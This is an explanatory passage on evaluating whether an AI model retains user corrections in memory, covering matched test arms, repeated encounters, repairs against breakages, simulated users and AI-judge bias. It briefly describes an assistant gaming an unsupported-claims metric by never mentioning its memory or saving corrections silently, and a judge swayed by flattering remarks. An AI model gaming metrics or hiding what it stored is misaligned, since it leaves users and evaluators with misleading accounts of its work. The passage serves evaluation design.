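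The test assumes that the 40 pairs are independent. If all 40 tasks tested the euro rule in one account, a single good note could determine the outcome of most of them, and the result would be weak evidence about other corrections. Fresh accounts avoid this problem, but they also prevent corrections from interfering with one another, as they might in the consultant's real account. A second test could put many corrections into each account and compare whole accounts.

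No single measure is enough. An assistant that learned nothing would never misapply a correction, and one that used euros everywhere would have a perfect recurrence rate on the euro rule. An assistant could reduce its share of unsupported claims to zero by never mentioning its memory, so the tester should also report how often the assistant saved a correction without saying so.

### Does a repaired mistake stay repaired?

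A single good report after a correction may be luck. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* by giving an agent the same tasks several times. In their method, self-directed repair, an agent that fails a task works out what went wrong and writes up to 24 short practice examples. The system uses these to train an adapter, as in Kongsilp's simulations, and stores the adapter for reuse on the same task or a similar one.

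The researchers gave the agent three more tries at each of 185 tasks it had failed in web research, command-line work and office software. They compared retrying with learned lessons to plain retrying, which stores nothing. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Solved at the first encounter | Also solved at the second | Solved at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrying | 42 | 22 (52.4%) | 18 (42.9%) |
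| Learned lessons | 52 | 40 (76.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |

A test of corrections should include at least three new tasks for each correction and report how often the assistant gets all of them right. When learned lessons were compared with plain retrying, the lessons looked only a little better after one encounter. By the third, almost twice as many tasks were still solved with lessons as with retrying. More than half of the successes from retrying had disappeared, as one would expect if many were lucky.

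Even with the lessons, a third of the repairs failed by the third encounter, and only 19% of the original mistakes stayed repaired throughout. The agent also had up to two full attempts at each encounter, but a consultant who received a report in dollars and then one in euros would count the dollar report as a repeat of the mistake. Because the tasks were identical each time, the 67.3% doesn't measure how well a lesson carries over to new work.

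The method's results also can't show much damage, because it uses a lesson only after the ordinary agent has failed. On 165 research questions, it fixed 28 wrong answers and broke none, but it never retried the questions the agent had got right. A lesson can be unhelpful when it is applied to the wrong task. When Kansal and colleagues deliberately loaded the least similar lesson, the agent recovered from 9.6% of its failures, which was worse than both plain retrying and the full method (27.7%). To measure damage, a tester has to apply the correction to tasks the assistant already got right.

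### Counting repairs and breakages separately

A final score can hide damage even when the test allows for it. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback*, Su and Su (2026) had a small model answer 200 school maths questions and then review its answers. One version of the review included a message about every false equation a calculator found. But a false equation isn't always a mistake, since a solution may quote it or mention it to reject it. In the scoped version, a second model tried to identify the equations the solution asserted, and the system sent messages only about the false ones among them.

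| Review | Wrong answers repaired (of 76) | Right answers broken (of 124) | Final number right (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arithmetic feedback | 2 | 1 | 125 |
| All false equations | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Scoped feedback | 1 | 0 | 125 |

The final scores are almost identical, but the full feedback repaired more answers and broke more. Su and Su express the relationship as

a₁ = a₀(1 − c) + (1 − a₀)r

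Here a₀ and a₁ are the shares of right answers before and after the review, c is the share of right answers that the review makes wrong, and r is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Many combinations of c and r can give the same final score. A consultant might well prefer an assistant that corrects fewer wrong answers but makes no right ones wrong, especially if errors introduced into reports are hard to notice.

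With no broken answers among 124, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate still extends to 2.9%, so the zero in the table doesn't prove that scoped feedback is safe. The difference between three broken answers and none could also easily be chance (p = 0.25). In a test with 40 out-of-scope tasks, the interval for a perfect result would extend to about 9%.

These were revisions within one task, so the study did not test memory. But its way of counting applies directly to corrections. In the invented example, it separates the 16 fixed tasks from the 2 broken ones.

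### Can a program play the user?

A large test needs many corrections and a month of ordinary conversation for each account, so testers often have a language model play the user. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with five real AI researchers. The comparison used 790 moments from the researchers' work with agents, and the researcher had corrected the agent in 357 of them.

The simulator made a correction in 95% of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent in 94% of the others. But its correction matched the researcher's complaint only 67% of the time. These mismatches wouldn't ruin a test that scores the assistant on whatever the simulated user asked for. They would matter more in a test meant to estimate how well an assistant retains real people's corrections.

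Simulated users may also be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were more cooperative, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes ways to check whether simulated users behave like real ones. One is to compare how their feedback changes after the agent makes an error. Another is to compare the share of the information in a conversation that comes from the user, by converting each share to odds and dividing the simulated users' odds by the real users'. If simulated users supplied 60% of the information and real users 40%, the ratio would be 1.5 ÷ 0.67, or about 2.25. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match. When the ratio is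 high, a simulated consultant might write "euros in client reports, but not in internal budgets" where a real one would write "euros please".

It therefore seems best to take the correction from real conversations, with the user's permission, and use simulated users mainly for the unrelated work that fills the delay. A fixed message also ensures that every assistant receives the same correction when a tester compares several. Zhou and colleagues let their simulated users respond to what each system had done. This is more natural, but it meant that the systems could receive different corrections.

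### Errors in the scoring

A short program can check whether an assistant followed some corrections, such as a word limit, but many others are harder to check. In one of the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 19 of 31 rules couldn't be judged reliably from what the program could observe while the agent worked. A test with 40 corrections and two arms produces 80 in-scope reports, so people can read all of them. Larger tests usually rely on an AI judge, whose errors can change the result.

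*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. In the invented test, such a judge would on average flag mistakes in 46% of the reports written without the correction, when the true figure is 60%, and in 25% of those written with it, which happens to be right. The measured reduction in reports with mistakes would be 46% instead of 58%.

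The tester can undo this bias if people label a sample of the reports, so that the judge's error rates are known:

True share correct = (share the judge passes + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct reports that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong reports that it fails. For the reports without the correction, the true share of correct reports is (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40, so the true rate of mistakes is 60%. In one case, Lee and colleagues calculated that about 200 labelled examples were enough to narrow the confidence interval to 10 percentage points.

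The formula can make things worse if the judge is weak or treats the two arms differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that AI judges were much worse at grading one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Adjusting the scores with the same error rates for both models could give high confidence that the worse model was better. In a test of corrections, a judge might be more lenient towards a report that begins "As you asked, prices are in euros". The tester should remove such remarks before judging, hide which arm each report came from, and have people label examples from both arms.

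The tester should also report how often the judge couldn't decide. Zhou and colleagues counted only confirmed violations but kept the undecided questions in the total, so a judge that was often unsure would make an assistant look better.

Results would vary between runs even with a perfect judge. Before learning anything, the agent that Kansal and colleagues used solved between 48.3% and 56.2% of the same command-line tasks in three identical runs. In PAST-Bench, the average gain from stored experience rose from 0.13 to 0.15 with an improved version of Hermes Agent. But the gains varied by 0.04 and 0.06 between runs, so Xue and colleagues don't treat the difference as a stable improvement.

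A simple check for chance differences is to run the matched arm twice. If an assistant made the mistake at random half the time, comparing two runs without any correction would show about 10 of 40 tasks "fixed" and 10 "broken". Running each task several times also helps, as Vahdat and Vaezipoor did with five runs per scenario. But a tester who treated five runs of 40 tasks as 200 independent results would be too confident, because the runs still cover only 40 tasks.

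### What can the consultant test at home?

The consultant has no logs and can't freeze the assistant's memory, but can still run a small version of the test. It needs six requests for short reports, each for a different client for whom the assistant would normally use dollars. None of the requests should mention currency.

The consultant makes the correction once, ends the session and waits a day, then enters each request in two new chats, one with memory off and one with it on. Turning memory off removes more than this one correction, so it's a rough substitute for a matched arm. The consultant shouldn't comment on the currency in any of these chats, because the assistant might save it. If memory can't be turned off, the consultant can try six similar requests before making the correction, though a change to the model could then affect the comparison.

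If all six reports change from dollars to euros, the exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.03. With five reports, it would be about 0.06. Two or three reports are therefore weak evidence, even if all of them are right. The reports also may not be fully independent, since the assistant could remember the first when it writes the second.

The consultant should also ask for an internal budget and check that it stays in dollars, then try requests for a few new clients a month later. To check the assistant's claim that it has learned, the consultant only needs to write down what it said on the first day and look for the note in the settings, though a summary page may omit the note.

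If a report still comes out in dollars, the consultant can narrow down the cause by opening a new chat and pasting the rule about euros above the same request. If the new report is in euros, the assistant can follow the rule, and the stored version was probably missing, badly worded or overlooked. If the prices are still in dollars, the assistant isn't following the rule even when it's in the prompt, so saving another note is unlikely to help.
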